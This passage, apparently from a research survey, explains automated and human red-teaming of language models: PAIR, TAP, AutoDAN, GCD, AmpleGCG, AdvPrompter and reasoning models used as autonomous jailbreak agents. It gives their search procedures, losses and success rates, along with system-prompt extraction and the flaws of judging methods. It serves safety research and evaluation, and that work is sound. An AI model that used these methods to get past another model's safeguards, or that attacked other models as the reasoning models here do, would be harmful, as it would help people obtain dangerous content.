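All the closed models in these experiments date from early 2025 or before. Matt Fredrikson, who helped develop GCG and now heads the security company Gray Swan AI, made a more recent claim on a podcast on 24 September 2026. According to the summary in CyberScoop's *Jailbreaks, sandboxes, and the limits of AI safeguards*, he described jailbreaks found on small open-weight models that "transferred straight to frontier systems". It is unclear from the summary whether these were optimised strings or readable prompts, or when they transferred. He may well have been referring to the 2023 results, which he helped produce, so the claim isn't evidence that suffixes transfer to the closed models of 2026.

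Current models still have universal jailbreaks in another sense. Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, a 2026 interview with Adam Gleave of the research organisation FAR.AI, covers FAR.AI's tests of frontier models. FAR.AI calls a jailbreak universal if it gets detailed answers to at least 75 per cent of the questions in one area of harm, such as ransomware or explosives. Its testers found such jailbreaks for less than $300 each in model fees, without adapting their attempts to the model's refusals, and a few worked in as many as four areas. But these were mostly readable prompts that relied on social engineering and pressure, and Cognitive Revolution reports that scrambling characters and other obfuscation added only a little.

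## Red teaming with prompts written by people or models

Before GCG existed, red teams were already writing readable prompts like those of FAR.AI's testers, but often with a different aim from GCG's. GCG starts from a request that the model refuses. A company about to release a chatbot may not know which questions will cause trouble, so it wants to find many kinds of failure before its users do.

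### One model questions another

Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, used a language model to write the questions. They wanted fluent questions that users might plausibly ask, unlike the strings that Wallace and colleagues had found with gradients. Their method has three steps:

1. A language model writes a large number of questions.
2. The target model answers each one.
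3. A classifier flags the harmful answers.

The target was a chatbot based on Gopher, a DeepMind model with 280 billion parameters. Gopher also wrote the questions. The classifier was a much smaller version of Gopher, trained on the Bot-Adversarial Dialogue dataset (BAD), in which paid workers tried to provoke chatbots. The method doesn't use the target's gradients, so it works on any model that returns text.

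Perez and colleagues tried four ways of writing the questions. In the zero-shot version, they gave Gopher the words "List of questions to ask someone" and let it continue the list. They collected half a million different questions, of which 18,444, or 3.7 per cent, got an offensive reply.

The few-shot version put five of these questions into the prompt as examples. The program chose each example with a probability proportional to

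$$e^{r(x,y)/T}$$

where $r(x,y)$ is the classifier's estimate, from 0 to 1, that the reply $y$ to question $x$ is offensive. With $T = 0.1$, a question with an estimate of 0.9 was about 3,000 times as likely to become an example as one with an estimate of 0.1.

For the supervised version, they trained Gopher further on the zero-shot questions that had drawn offensive replies. Reinforcement learning then started from this trained model and rewarded it for each new question by

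$$-\log(1 - r(x,y))$$

The reward is 0.7 when the estimate is 0.5 and 4.6 when it is 0.99. A model trained only on this reward could keep repeating one successful question, so Perez and colleagues added a penalty on the KL divergence from the supervised model and tried three weights for it. The table compares the results, in per cent, with those for the questions that people wrote for BAD. The middle column shows the share of three-word sequences that are unique, as a measure of variety.

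| Source of questions | Offensive replies | Unique sequences | Offensive questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 3.7 | 70.5 | 2.3 |
| Few-shot | 7.7 | 66.8 | 7.1 |
| Supervised | 8.7 | 61.6 | 9.0 |
| Reinforcement, penalty 0.4 | 13.9 | 60.5 | 13.5 |
| Reinforcement, penalty 0.35 | 27.7 | 33.3 | 19.5 |
| Reinforcement, penalty 0.3 | 42.3 | 23.3 | 18.9 |
| People (BAD) | 11.7 | 69.1 | 35.6 |

At these rates, 2,598 questions (the number in BAD) would draw about 96 offensive replies with the zero-shot method, 200 with few-shot, 226 with supervised training and 1,099 with the weakest penalty. But many of those 1,099 would be the same failure, because 78 per cent of the questions generated with that penalty contained the word "invisible", as in "If you were invisible, what would you do?" The 42.3 per cent rate may also be too high, because the same classifier supplied the rewards and scored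 the results, so the model could have learned to exploit the classifier's mistakes.

A higher hit rate doesn't always reduce variety. When a seven-billion-parameter Gopher model wrote the questions, lowering $T$ from 1 to 0.001 raised the few-shot hit rate from 5.4 to 13.4 per cent, and the questions stayed just as varied. But the share of offensive questions also rose, from 7 to 36 per cent, and offensive questions are more likely to get offensive replies.

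Readable questions helped Perez and colleagues find the causes of failures. They traced one offensive joke to 546 copies in the training data, which a developer could delete. They also listed the 100 phrases most strongly associated with offensive replies, 37 of which didn't appear in the BAD dataset. They then replaced the classifier with a text search and found 1,709 replies that copied at least 13 consecutive words from the training data. But the method finds only the kinds of harm that the classifier or search can detect.

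### Human red teams and planned coverage

*Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) describes how the AI company Anthropic paid 324 people in the United States, mostly $7.50 to $9.50 for five conversations, to get harmful replies from chatbots. At each turn the worker saw two replies and chose the more harmful one, which gave Anthropic data for training safer models. The workers made 38,961 attempts and rated about 35 per cent of them successful, though reviewers often disagreed about what counted as success. Models trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback became harder to attack as their size increased from 2.7 to 52 billion parameters, while models without this training didn't. About 50 people made 80 per cent of the attempts, and some reused a template with a word or two changed, so the attempts were less varied than their number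 suggests. Nobody tried to get harmful code, and Anthropic's staff found role-play attacks that the workers had missed.

One way to avoid such gaps is to plan the coverage in advance. In *Holistic Automated Red Teaming for Large Language Models*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2024) listed 2,255 specific topics in eight areas of risk. They combined the topics with six styles of question, such as role play and false premises, and used GPT-3.5 to generate about 128,000 questions spread evenly over the list. The results showed where each model was weak. For example, Llama-2-7B-Chat got a safety score of 96 out of 100 for questions about crime but only 76 for environmental and social ethics. Even so, a plan can cover only the risks that people think of or a model suggests.

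### PAIR and TAP: revising a prompt after each reply

Other methods start with one harmful request, as GCG does. *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries* (Chao, Robey and colleagues, 2023) introduced Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement (PAIR), in which an attacker model writes a prompt and revises it based on the target's replies.

Suppose the target is one of the models that Kim and colleagues trained never to use the word "purple". The attacker model sends a question about what color red and blue make, and the target replies evasively. A judge marks the attack as a failure. The attacker model receives the prompt, the reply and the judge's score, writes a short assessment of what to improve, and then writes a new prompt requesting a children's story about a plum. The target receives each new prompt without the earlier conversation, so the final prompt has to work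 on its own.

PAIR runs 30 of these conversations for each request and stops each after three prompts, so it makes at most 90 queries. Chao and colleagues used Mixtral, an open-weight model, as the attacker and tested 100 harmful requests. PAIR succeeded on 88 per cent of them against Vicuna, 73 per cent against Gemini Pro, 51 per cent against GPT-3.5 and 48 per cent against GPT-4. It succeeded on only 4 per cent against Llama 2, 3 per cent against Claude 1 and none against Claude 2.

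Successful attacks took an average of 10 queries on Vicuna and 13.7 on Claude 1. These averages exclude failed attacks, which each used all 90 queries. With failures included, the method used about 22 queries per jailbreak on Vicuna and 2,900 on Claude 1. Both figures are far below the 256,000 candidates that GCG tests for a single request.

Revising the prompt contributed less to PAIR's success than the design suggests. When Chao and colleagues allowed up to 12 prompts per conversation, most jailbreaks still came from the first or second prompt, so PAIR seems to depend heavily on making many fresh starts. The attacker's instructions also matter. They used three sets, based on role play, logical argument and appeals to authority, and with the role-play instructions alone the attacker found 82 jailbreaks on Vicuna.

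Mehrotra, Zampetakis and colleagues (2023), in *Tree of Attacks*, extended PAIR with a method called Tree of Attacks with Pruning (TAP). It repeats four steps up to ten times:

1. The attacker model writes four variations of each current prompt.
2. An evaluator model discards variations that no longer ask for what the attacker wants.
3. The target answers the remaining prompts, and the evaluator scores each reply from 1 to 10. A score of 10 ends the search.
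4. The program keeps the ten prompts with the best scores.

In the purple example, step 2 would discard a question about the colour of lemons before it used a query. *Persona-Conditioned Adversarial Prompting* (2026) describes TAP as a beam search over prompts, so TAP resembles HotFlip's search over token swaps.

For Mehrotra and colleagues' tests on 50 AdvBench requests, the next table shows success rates in per cent and the average number of queries per request.

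| Target | PAIR success | PAIR queries | TAP success | TAP queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-13B | 94 | 14.7 | 98 | 11.8 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0 | 60.0 | 4 | 66.4 |
| GPT-3.5 | 56 | 37.7 | 76 | 23.1 |
| GPT-4 | 60 | 39.6 | 90 | 28.8 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 44 | 47.1 | 84 | 22.5 |
| GPT-4o | 78 | 40.3 | 94 | 16.2 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 24 | 55.0 | 60 | 116.2 |

TAP did better than PAIR on every model in the table, usually with fewer queries. GPT-4 both guided the search and judged the replies, which could inflate the success rates. However, Mehrotra and colleagues report similar rates when they labelled the replies themselves.

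They also tested each part of the method on GPT-4 Turbo. When the attacker wrote only one variation at a time, success fell from 84 to 48 per cent, even though they ran this version 40 times per request. When the program skipped step 2, success fell to 72 per cent and the number of queries more than doubled, because off-topic prompts can then fill all ten places and push out the useful ones.

### Attackers trained for the job

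PAIR and TAP use ordinary models with special instructions, but Zhang and colleagues trained a model to attack. They first trained it to write the red teamer's messages in the conversations that Ganguli and colleagues had collected. They then had it propose several messages at each turn, kept the one that drew the least safe reply, and trained it further on the kept messages. After the first stage alone, the attacker steadily lowered the safety scores of four of its six targets over five turns.

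More recent work uses reinforcement learning to reward models for finding inputs that produce a chosen behaviour. *Jailbreaking and Mitigation of Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models*, a survey, describes "investigator agents" from 2025 that were trained this way and discovered readable strategies such as repetition. According to the survey, even investigators with one billion parameters jailbroke much larger models.

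Companies also train models to attack other models. In Latent Space's *Red-Teaming after Mythos*, a 2026 interview, GCG co-developer Zico Kolter said that frontier models are bad at red teaming because they often refuse to attack other models. Gray Swan, the company he co-founded with Fredrikson, trains its own attacker, Shade, with data from human red teamers. Kolter said that Shade is now better than people at breaking models. Fredrikson more cautiously said that it finds more failures in a fixed time on specific tasks but isn't yet superhuman. Their claims are weak evidence because Gray Swan sells Shade and neither of them gave figures.

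### Reasoning models as attackers

Some general models will attack other models without special training. Hagendorff, Derner and Oliver (2026), in *Large reasoning models are autonomous jailbreak agents*, gave four reasoning models written instructions to jailbreak nine other models. Reasoning models work through a problem before they answer, and the target couldn't see the attacker's reasoning. Unlike in PAIR, the target could see the whole conversation, so the attacker could begin with harmless questions and gradually ask for more.

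Hagendorff and colleagues tested 70 harmful requests in conversations of ten turns each. Three judge models scored every reply from 0 to 5, and only a 5 counted as a success. That score was meant for detailed instructions that a layperson could follow. They report an overall success rate of 97.14 per cent, which means that 68 of the 70 requests succeeded in at least one of the 36 combinations of attacker and target, so the rate for a typical combination was much lower.

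Results varied by attacker. DeepSeek-R1 succeeded on 90 per cent of the requests against at least one target, Grok 3 Mini on 87 per cent, Gemini 2.5 Flash on 71 per cent and Qwen3 235B on 13 per cent. Qwen3 often revealed its strategy to the target or started trying to prevent the jailbreak. Results varied just as much by target. At least one attacker succeeded on 90 per cent of the requests to DeepSeek-V3, 61 per cent of those to GPT-4o and 3 per cent of those to Claude 4 Sonnet.

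Hagendorff and colleagues ran two control experiments. In the first, they sent the requests directly, and no target gave a maximally harmful reply to more than about 4 per cent of them, so the conversations made a difference. In the second, they used DeepSeek-V3, which isn't a reasoning model, as the attacker on some of the requests. Only 4 of 900 replies reached the maximum score, and the researchers concluded that reasoning is essential.

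That conclusion is too strong. DeepSeek-V3's average harm score as an attacker was 0.89, well below DeepSeek-R1's 1.85 but above the 0.55 for Qwen3, which does reason. Reasoning probably helped, but it wasn't enough by itself. The attackers' tactics were also unoriginal. Most came from the instructions, and the most common were flattery, claims of an educational purpose and hypothetical situations.

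### The gap between attacker and target

Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025), in *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, measured how much the attacker's general ability matters. They trained the attackers on about 1,500 harmful examples so that they would stop refusing to help, then tested more than 600 attacker-target pairs with PAIR, TAP and two other methods on 50 HarmBench requests. They measured ability with MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning in many subjects.

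For an attacker with score $a$ and a target with score $t$, both written as fractions, the capability gap is

$$\delta = \log\frac{a}{1-a} - \log\frac{t}{1-t}$$

If $p$ is the attack success rate, the typical relationship across their targets was

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = 1.73\,\delta - 0.79$$

When the attacker and the target have the same score, the formula predicts a success rate of 31 per cent. An attacker that scores 80 per cent should succeed on 71 per cent of requests to a target that scores 60 per cent. With the scores reversed, the predicted rate is 8 per cent. These rates favour the attacker because they use the best of the four methods for each pair and count a request as a success if any of up to 25 attempts works.

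The evidence that capability affects an attack's success is stronger for attackers than for targets. Panfilov and colleagues compared many attackers on the same target, and the more capable ones usually did better. This also helps explain Kolter's observation about frontier models, since the attackers in this study no longer refused. More capable targets were harder to jailbreak, but they may also have had better safety training. Four early Llama models were much more robust than their scores predicted, probably because of their safety training.

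Small models trained to attack other models are another exception. An investigator with one billion parameters would have a low MMLU-Pro score, so the formula would predict little success against a much larger model. Panfilov and colleagues acknowledge that their measure could miss such specialists, but add that attackers trained on one target often do poorly on newer ones.

They also used the formula to predict that human red teamers will become less effective as models improve. They assumed that a human would score 89.8 per cent on MMLU-Pro and that future attacks would resemble the four they tested. But people can discover new tactics and reuse them, and FAR.AI's tests show that readable prompts could still jailbreak frontier models in 2026.

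### How the two approaches differ

The table compares typical token-level attacks with typical prompt-generation red teaming.

| | Token-level attack | Prompt-generation red teaming |
|---|---|---|
| What the search changes | Individual tokens | Whole prompts or conversations |
| What guides it | Gradients or output probabilities | Judgements of the target's replies |
| Access needed | Weights, or at least probabilities | Text replies |
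| Cost | About 256,000 candidates per GCG run | Often tens of queries per request |
| Readability | Usually nonsense | Ordinary language |
| Purpose | The worst case for a given request | A varied sample of failures users might meet |

Each of these differences has exceptions. Song and colleagues found universal triggers by adjusting the input to a text generator instead of swapping individual tokens. Other methods, which the next section covers, combine token search with readable prompts.

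A judge can also guide a token search, as in Geisler and colleagues' version of GCG, which rewards harmful replies. Perez and colleagues use reinforcement learning, which does compute gradients, but these adjust the model that writes the questions. The method needs only text from the target model.

An attacker with a suffix that transfers needs no special access to the final target. Some prompt-based tests need more than the model's text replies. Perez and colleagues could recognise copied training data only because they had that data, so an outsider with the same questions couldn't have run the check.

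The difference in cost can also be misleading. A universal suffix takes a lot of compute to find but almost none to reuse, while human red teaming can be expensive from the start. At the rates that Ganguli and colleagues paid most of their workers, 38,961 conversations would cost roughly $58,000 to $74,000. A search that needs little compute is also of little use if it fails. On Llama-2-7B, Mehrotra and colleagues list a success rate of 54 per cent for GCG and 4 per cent for TAP, although a later test by Chao and colleagues, with other requests and a different judge, put GCG at 2 per cent.

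Token searches can produce readable text, such as Arockiaraj and colleagues' grammatical triggers, and models that write prompts can produce near-nonsense. Perez and colleagues' samples include the question "If you can be invisible and be invisible, would you be invincible?"

The purpose of a search depends more on how the tester sets it up than on whether it changes tokens or whole prompts. PAIR and TAP search for a way to get one particular request answered, as GCG does, while Jones and colleagues used token search to find failures that an auditor hadn't specified in advance. A developer therefore can't use TAP's success rate to estimate how often ordinary users will get harmful replies. The 3.7 per cent that Perez and colleagues found with zero-shot questions is closer to such an estimate, but only if users ask the kinds of questions that Gopher generated.

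## Methods that combine token search with readable prompts

GCG can push a model towards an exact reply, but its suffixes are nonsense that a simple filter can detect. PAIR and TAP produce prompts in ordinary language, but they rely on a judge's rating of each reply, which is much coarser feedback than a probability. Several methods try to combine the advantages of both, usually by replacing one part of a loop that all these attacks share.

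### The shared loop

Nasr and colleagues divide an attack into four steps: propose candidates, score them, select some, and update how the attacker proposes new ones. The table shows these steps for GCG, PAIR and an attacker model that Nasr's team trained with reinforcement learning.

| Step | GCG | PAIR | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Propose | Random token swaps from gradient shortlists | A model writes a whole prompt | A model writes a whole prompt |
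| Score | Probability of the target string | A judge's rating of the reply | A scoring function made for the defence under attack |
| Select | The swap with the lowest loss | Any prompt that the judge calls a success | The best of five attempts in a session |
| Update | The new suffix gives a new gradient | The attacker model reads its earlier prompts, the replies and the scores | As in PAIR, but training also changes the attacker's weights between sessions |

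PAIR differs from GCG mainly in how it proposes and scores candidates, and from the reinforcement-learning attacker mainly in how it updates. If a story about a plum gets a model to break the purple rule, PAIR's next conversation still starts from scratch, whereas training makes the reinforcement-learning attacker more likely to try stories again. Nasr and colleagues ran 32 sessions of five attempts for each case, so the training had plenty of attempts to compare.

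### Searching for fluent text

Penalising improbable text when scoring candidates is not a very effective way to make GCG's suffixes readable, because the candidates come from shortlists chosen by gradient, and those tokens rarely fit the sentence. Changing a token early in a suffix can also spoil the sense of everything after it.

Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *AutoDAN*, avoided both problems by writing the suffix from left to right and considering readability when they made the shortlist. To rank a possible next token $x$, their program computes

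$$w\,s_x + \log p(x \mid \text{text so far})$$

Here $s_x$ is the slope of the target string's log probability with respect to the one-hot entry for $x$, and $w$ is 3. The program runs the model on the 512 highest-scoring tokens and ranks them again, using the target's true log probability instead of the slope. It then draws a token at random, favouring those with high scores, and repeats these steps at the same position until the top candidate stops changing. It fixes that token and moves on to the next.

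Adding the two terms gives the attack more influence where several next words are plausible. In an invented example, two possible next words have probabilities of 0.10 and 0.05. Their logarithms differ by 0.7, so the second word ranks first if the attack term favours it by 1. After "by inject", "ing" might have a probability of 0.98 and the next most likely token 0.001. Their logarithms differ by 6.9, so "ing" still ranks first even if the attack term favours the other token by 1.

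Zhu and colleagues optimised each suffix on 25 AdvBench requests and tested it on 25 new ones. The table gives success rates in per cent, with and without a perplexity filter that rejects 10 per cent of ordinary user prompts.

| Model | Method | Suffix perplexity | No filter | With filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | GCG | 287,884 | 96.4 | 0.0 |
| Vicuna-7B | GCG with a perplexity penalty | 1,143 | 86.9 | 21.1 |
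| Vicuna-7B | AutoDAN | 12 | 88.0 | 88.0 |
| Guanaco-7B | GCG | 615,979 | 96.0 | 0.0 |
| Guanaco-7B | GCG with a perplexity penalty | 287 | 87.2 | 69.6 |
| Guanaco-7B | AutoDAN | 42 | 89.3 | 89.3 |

Without a filter, making the prompts readable lowered the attack success rate by seven or eight percentage points. Song and colleagues had similarly found that their natural triggers were slightly less effective against classifiers than nonsensical ones. AutoDAN's suffixes were more predictable than ordinary user prompts, which had a median perplexity of 126.

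The readable suffixes also transferred better to other models. Zhu and colleagues optimised suffixes on Vicuna-7B alone and tested them on OpenAI's models through Microsoft's Azure service, which filters both prompts and replies. AutoDAN succeeded 58.9 per cent of the time on GPT-3.5 and 28.9 per cent on GPT-4, compared with 12.8 per cent and zero for GCG. Zhu and colleagues also argue that readable suffixes generalise better from a single request. On Vicuna, AutoDAN suffixes optimised on one request worked on 77.6 per cent of new ones, compared with 44.0 per cent for GCG. But on Pythia-12B, GCG did better, and AutoDAN succeeded 82 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for requests with no suffix.

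The program produced some of the same tactics as handwritten jailbreaks without being given examples of them. Some suffixes moved the request into a fictional setting, a foreign language or a piece of code, while others added detailed instructions about format. The loss rewards only readable text and a compliant opening, so these tactics probably appear because they are among the easiest ways to get both. The same search can be used for other goals, such as extracting a hidden system prompt. With the first 16 tokens of that prompt as the target string, it made Vicuna-7B reveal the prompt 95.6 per cent of the time, compared with 2 per cent for simply asking for the instructions.

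Another attack from the same month is also called *AutoDAN* (2023). Subtitled *Generating Stealthy Jailbreak Prompts on Aligned Large Language Models*, it is the genetic algorithm that Huang and colleagues combined with IRIS. A language model writes the first generation of prompts as variations on one handwritten jailbreak, and the best prompts in each generation carry over unchanged to the next. The search stops when the target's reply contains no words from a list of refusal words. The handwritten prompt gives the search a fluent starting point but may limit what it can find.

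### Candidates from a diffusion model

Most language models generate text from left to right, so they are awkward to use for replacing a word in the middle of a sentence. A diffusion language model instead starts with a row of blanks and fills them in any order, using the words on both sides. *Greedy Coordinate Diffusion* (Turbal, Metevier and colleagues, 2026) used one to propose GCG's token swaps. The method, GCD, needs the target model's output probabilities but not its gradients.

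The search starts with 80 blanks and instructions that tell the diffusion model what the attacker wants. It repeats these steps up to 800 times:

1. Pick 20 of the 80 positions at random.
2. Blank out each of these in turn and ask the diffusion model for its 32 most likely tokens there.
3. Choose about 64 of the resulting 640 swaps to test.
4. Let the diffusion model fill any remaining blanks in one go, because the target model can't read a prompt with blanks in it.
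5. Score these drafts with the target model, keep the best swap and discard the rest of the draft.

The score is a weighted sum of three losses:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{target}} + \beta\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{perplexity}} + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{guard}}$$

The first is GCG's usual loss, and the second is high for improbable text. The third, which Turbal and colleagues use only in some tests, is high if a separate safety model would flag the prompt. Once the target model begins its reply with the exact target string, the program keeps searching but also generates full replies. A judge model rates these replies, and another model picks the final prompt from those with the best-rated replies.

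The table shows success rates, in per cent, on 48 harmful requests. Each attack had at most an hour per request.

| Attack | Llama-3-8B | Qwen-2.5-7B | Mistral-7B | Llama-3-70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request alone | 4.2 | 4.2 | 52.1 | 4.2 |
| GCG | 0.0 | 68.8 | 77.1 | 4.2 |
| PAIR | 4.2 | 25.0 | 41.7 | 20.8 |
| TAP | 6.3 | 33.3 | 50.0 | 16.7 |
| AutoDAN (genetic) | 0.0 | 91.7 | 95.8 | 0.0 |
| GCD | 85.4 | 97.9 | 100.0 | 70.8 |

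On Mistral, PAIR and TAP did worse than sending the request unchanged. Turbal and colleagues attribute such results to a "jailbreak tax", meaning that a rewritten prompt may get a willing answer only because it no longer asks for the harmful thing. For example, if the purple question is rewritten as a request for a story about a painter, the model might write a story that never names the colour. GCG avoids this by leaving the request intact. GCD does rewrite the request, but its target string restates what the attacker wants, so a prompt that has drifted off the subject should score poorly.

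The comparison somewhat overstates GCD's advantage. Turbal and colleagues compressed all the target models to four bits per weight, which seems to hurt GCG in particular. GCG succeeded 25 per cent of the time on the uncompressed Llama-3-8B but never on the compressed version. GCD also had two models to help it choose among its successful prompts, while GCG submitted the suffix its own procedure selected. Still, neither factor seems large enough to explain a gap of 60 percentage points or more on Llama 3.

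### Training a generator on search results

All these methods restart the search for each new request or set of requests. An alternative is to run many searches once, then train a network to produce similar results directly.

In 2019, Gil and colleagues trained a network to imitate HotFlip's character changes. They ran HotFlip on 13,815 toxic comments until a classifier gave each one less than a 15 per cent chance of being toxic. Each change became a training example, with the comment as the input and the position and new character as the answer. The trained network, DistFlip, needed 5.05 changes per comment to fool the classifier, compared with 4.5 for a HotFlip beam search. But it was 39 times as fast as the beam search, and 108 times as fast as the version of HotFlip that also runs the classifier on many of the swaps.

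DistFlip also worked on a model whose weights Gil and colleagues didn't have. They altered 136 toxic comments and sent them to Google's Perspective service, which estimates how toxic a text is. The average estimate fell from 0.90 to 0.67, and 42 per cent of the comments lost their toxic label, though some of these became "uncertain" rather than non-toxic. People still called 87.6 per cent of altered toxic comments toxic, compared with 89.8 per cent of unaltered ones.

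*AmpleGCG* applies the idea to jailbreak suffixes. GCG normally keeps one suffix and discards the other candidates, but many of those also work. On 30 requests to Llama-2-7B-Chat, trying every candidate instead of the one with the lowest loss raised success from 20 to 77 per cent, with an average of about 12,000 working suffixes for each request that succeeded. Liao and Sun, who developed the method, trained a language model on working suffixes for 318 requests. According to *AmpleGCG-Plus* (2024), which describes a successor, they used 200 suffixes per request so that easy requests wouldn't dominate the training data. The model can generate as many different suffixes for a new request as the attacker wants.

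The table shows the results for 100 new requests to Llama 2. A request counts as a success if any of the suffixes works.

| Method | Suffixes per request | Success (%) | Time for all requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG, separate searches | 1 | 1 | 122 hours |
| GCG, separate searches, all candidates | 192,000 | 16 | 122 hours |
| GCG, one universal search | 1 | 39 | 6 hours |
| GCG, one universal search, best suffix from each step | 257 | 94 | 6 hours |
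| AmpleGCG | 50 | 83 | 50 seconds |
| AmpleGCG | 200 | 99 | 6 minutes |

The separate searches look worse than they should, because Liao and Sun chose 56 of the requests from those on which such searches had failed. The universal search is a fairer comparison, and it reached 94 per cent without a generator. Much of AmpleGCG's success therefore comes from trying many suffixes, since on average only 11 of its 200 worked. The times also leave out the searches that produced the training data. At 122 hours per 100 requests, searching on Llama 2 for the 445 requests that Liao and Sun started with would take more than 500 hours.

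The generator's speed mainly helps someone who wants to try many requests and can make hundreds of attempts at each. With 200 suffixes per request, a version trained on suffixes for four open models got GPT-3.5 to comply with 92 per cent of 50 requests. GPT-4 complied with 6 per cent, or 12 per cent with 400 suffixes per request. The suffixes are as unreadable as GCG's, but repeating the request several times before the suffix lowers the perplexity of the whole prompt.

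### A generator that writes readable suffixes

Paulus, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2024), in *AdvPrompter*, trained a generator to write readable suffixes. They didn't use GCG's results or the target's gradients, only its output probabilities. Training alternates between two stages. In the first, the program builds a suffix for each harmful request one token at a time. The generator proposes 48 possible next tokens for each of four partial suffixes, and the program scores them by

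$$-\sum_{t} \frac{1}{t}\,\log p(y_t \mid \text{request, suffix}, y_{<t}) \;+\; \lambda \times \text{improbability of the suffix}$$

where $y_t$ is the $t$-th token of the target string and $y_{<t}$ are the tokens before it. The factor $1/t$ gives the opening word the most weight, which helps with the problem of suffixes that have a low average loss but still get a refusal. In the second stage, the generator trains on the suffixes that the program has just found. Its next proposals are then better, so the next round of search finds better suffixes too.

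Paulus and colleagues conclude that this kind of attack doesn't need gradients. Requiring the text to make sense rules out nearly every token, so the few that remain can be tested directly.

Training the generator took about 16 hours on two graphics processors for a target with seven billion parameters. The trained generator then produced a suffix in one or two seconds, compared with about 20 minutes for a GCG search on one request. The table gives success rates, in per cent, on AdvBench requests not used to train the generator. AutoDAN here is Zhu and colleagues' left-to-right search, and both it and GCG searched for universal suffixes.

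| Target | Method | One attempt | Ten attempts | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | GCG | 36.7 | 82.7 | 91,473 |
| Vicuna-7B | AutoDAN | 63.2 | 84.9 | 76 |
| Vicuna-7B | AdvPrompter | 33.4 | 87.5 | 12 |
| Llama-2-7B | GCG | 1.0 | 2.1 | 106,375 |
| Llama-2-7B | AutoDAN | 1.0 | 2.1 | 374 |
| Llama-2-7B | AdvPrompter | 1.0 | 7.7 | 87 |
| Llama-2-7B | AdvPrompter, trained on Vicuna suffixes first | 12.5 | 46.1 | 159 |

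On Vicuna, a single AdvPrompter attempt did no better than a single GCG attempt, but AdvPrompter could make more attempts with very little extra computation. On Llama 2, its generator first needed training on suffixes found for a model that was easier to attack. This suggests that the generator's training can stall when almost none of its early suffixes work.

AmpleGCG's 99 per cent success rate came from 200 attempts, so the gap between it and the 46 per cent on Llama 2 does not show that readability halves the success rate. If each AmpleGCG suffix had an independent 5.5 per cent chance of working (11 in 200), ten of them would succeed on 43 per cent of requests. This is only a rough guide, because the tests used different requests and different judges, but it gives no sign of a large penalty for readable text.

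A readable suffix can, however, change what the prompt asks for. In one case, the suffix turned a request to teach people how to bully others online into a request for an introduction to phrases that bullies use, so that readers could recognise them. Llama and Vicuna will answer that, and a test that only looks for refusal phrases counted the harmless reply as a success. When Paulus and colleagues used GPT-4 as a stricter judge, success rates fell by 10 to 15 per cent for all the methods.

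### Universal triggers found by prompting

Universal triggers can also be found without gradients. *Cats Confuse Reasoning LLM* (Rajeev, Ramamurthy and colleagues, 2025) adapted PAIR to look for irrelevant sentences that make reasoning models get mathematics problems wrong. GPT-4o adds text to a problem, and a check on the wording tries to ensure that the problem's meaning hasn't changed. A target model answers, and a judge compares the answer with the correct one. If the answer is right, GPT-4o tries again, up to 20 times.

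Reasoning models are slow and expensive to query thousands of times, so Rajeev and colleagues searched on DeepSeek V3, a cheaper model that answers without a long chain of reasoning. V3 had solved 1,618 of 2,000 problems, and the attack made it fail on 574 of these. They then gave the 574 altered problems to DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model from early 2025, which got 114 wrong.

Many of those apparent failures weren't errors by R1. When people checked the altered problems, only 60 per cent still meant the same as the originals, so the check on wording had evidently missed many changes in meaning. R1's answer was wrong on about 80 per cent of the problems that kept their meaning. That leaves roughly 55 genuine failures, or one in ten of the attacks that had worked on V3.

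To find universal triggers, Rajeev and colleagues read through the successful attacks and picked out three additions that didn't depend on the problem: some advice about saving money, a fact about how much cats sleep, and a question that suggests a number as the answer. They added each to 225 new problems. R1's error rate was 1.5 per cent without a trigger. With the triggers, it was 4.5 per cent, counting a problem as wrong if any of the three led to a wrong answer.

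This threefold increase is weaker evidence than it looks. If the 1.5 per cent is the error rate for a single attempt, three independent attempts with no trigger would produce at least one error on 4.4 per cent of problems. The true figure would be lower, because the errors would tend to fall on the same hard problems. The results for single triggers avoid this problem. Individually, the triggers multiplied R1's error rate by 1.7, 1.0 and 2.0, but on 225 problems even a doubling means only three or four more wrong answers. If the results follow the order in which Rajeev and colleagues list the triggers, the fact about cats had no effect on R1, although they claim in their abstract that it more than doubles the chance of an error. The most effective trigger was the question that suggests an answer, which isn't really irrelevant and might mislead a person too.

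The triggers also made some replies longer. With a trigger, 16 per cent of R1's replies and 10 per cent of those from OpenAI's o1 were more than twice as long as the same model's replies to the original problems. Longer replies cost the operator more even when the answer is right. But a reasoning model's replies also vary in length when it gets the same problem twice, so some of the increase may not be due to the triggers.

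## Measuring success and comparing the two approaches

Most published success rates depend on an automatic judge and on how many tries the attacker gets. Either can determine whether a token search such as GCG or a method that writes readable prompts, such as PAIR, looks better. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) ran both attacks on three open-weight models, using 50 AdvBench requests for each model. When they counted every reply without a refusal phrase as a success, PAIR succeeded 91 per cent of the time and GCG 66 per cent. When a model judged how useful the replies were, GCG scored 27 per cent and PAIR 21 per cent, though a gap that small could be chance. PAIR could also collect up to nine replies per request, while GCG got one.

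### Counting replies that don't refuse

Many early papers measured success with a simple program that searches the reply for phrases such as "I'm sorry" or "I cannot" and counts the attack as successful if it finds none. Suppose a user asks for an insulting poem about a neighbour, and the model replies "Sure, here is an insulting poem about your neighbour" but then writes a harmless one. The program counts this as a jailbreak. If the model instead writes "I'm sorry to say this about anyone, but" and continues with a vicious poem, the program counts a refusal.

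Such mistakes can account for nearly all of an attack's apparent success. One attack that Nguyen and colleagues tested translates each request into languages such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic, then translates the reply back into English. Its success rate was 96.0 per cent when replies were checked for refusal phrases and 2.7 per cent under the stricter judge. Of the 50 Vicuna replies the researchers read, 31 only translated the request back instead of answering it.

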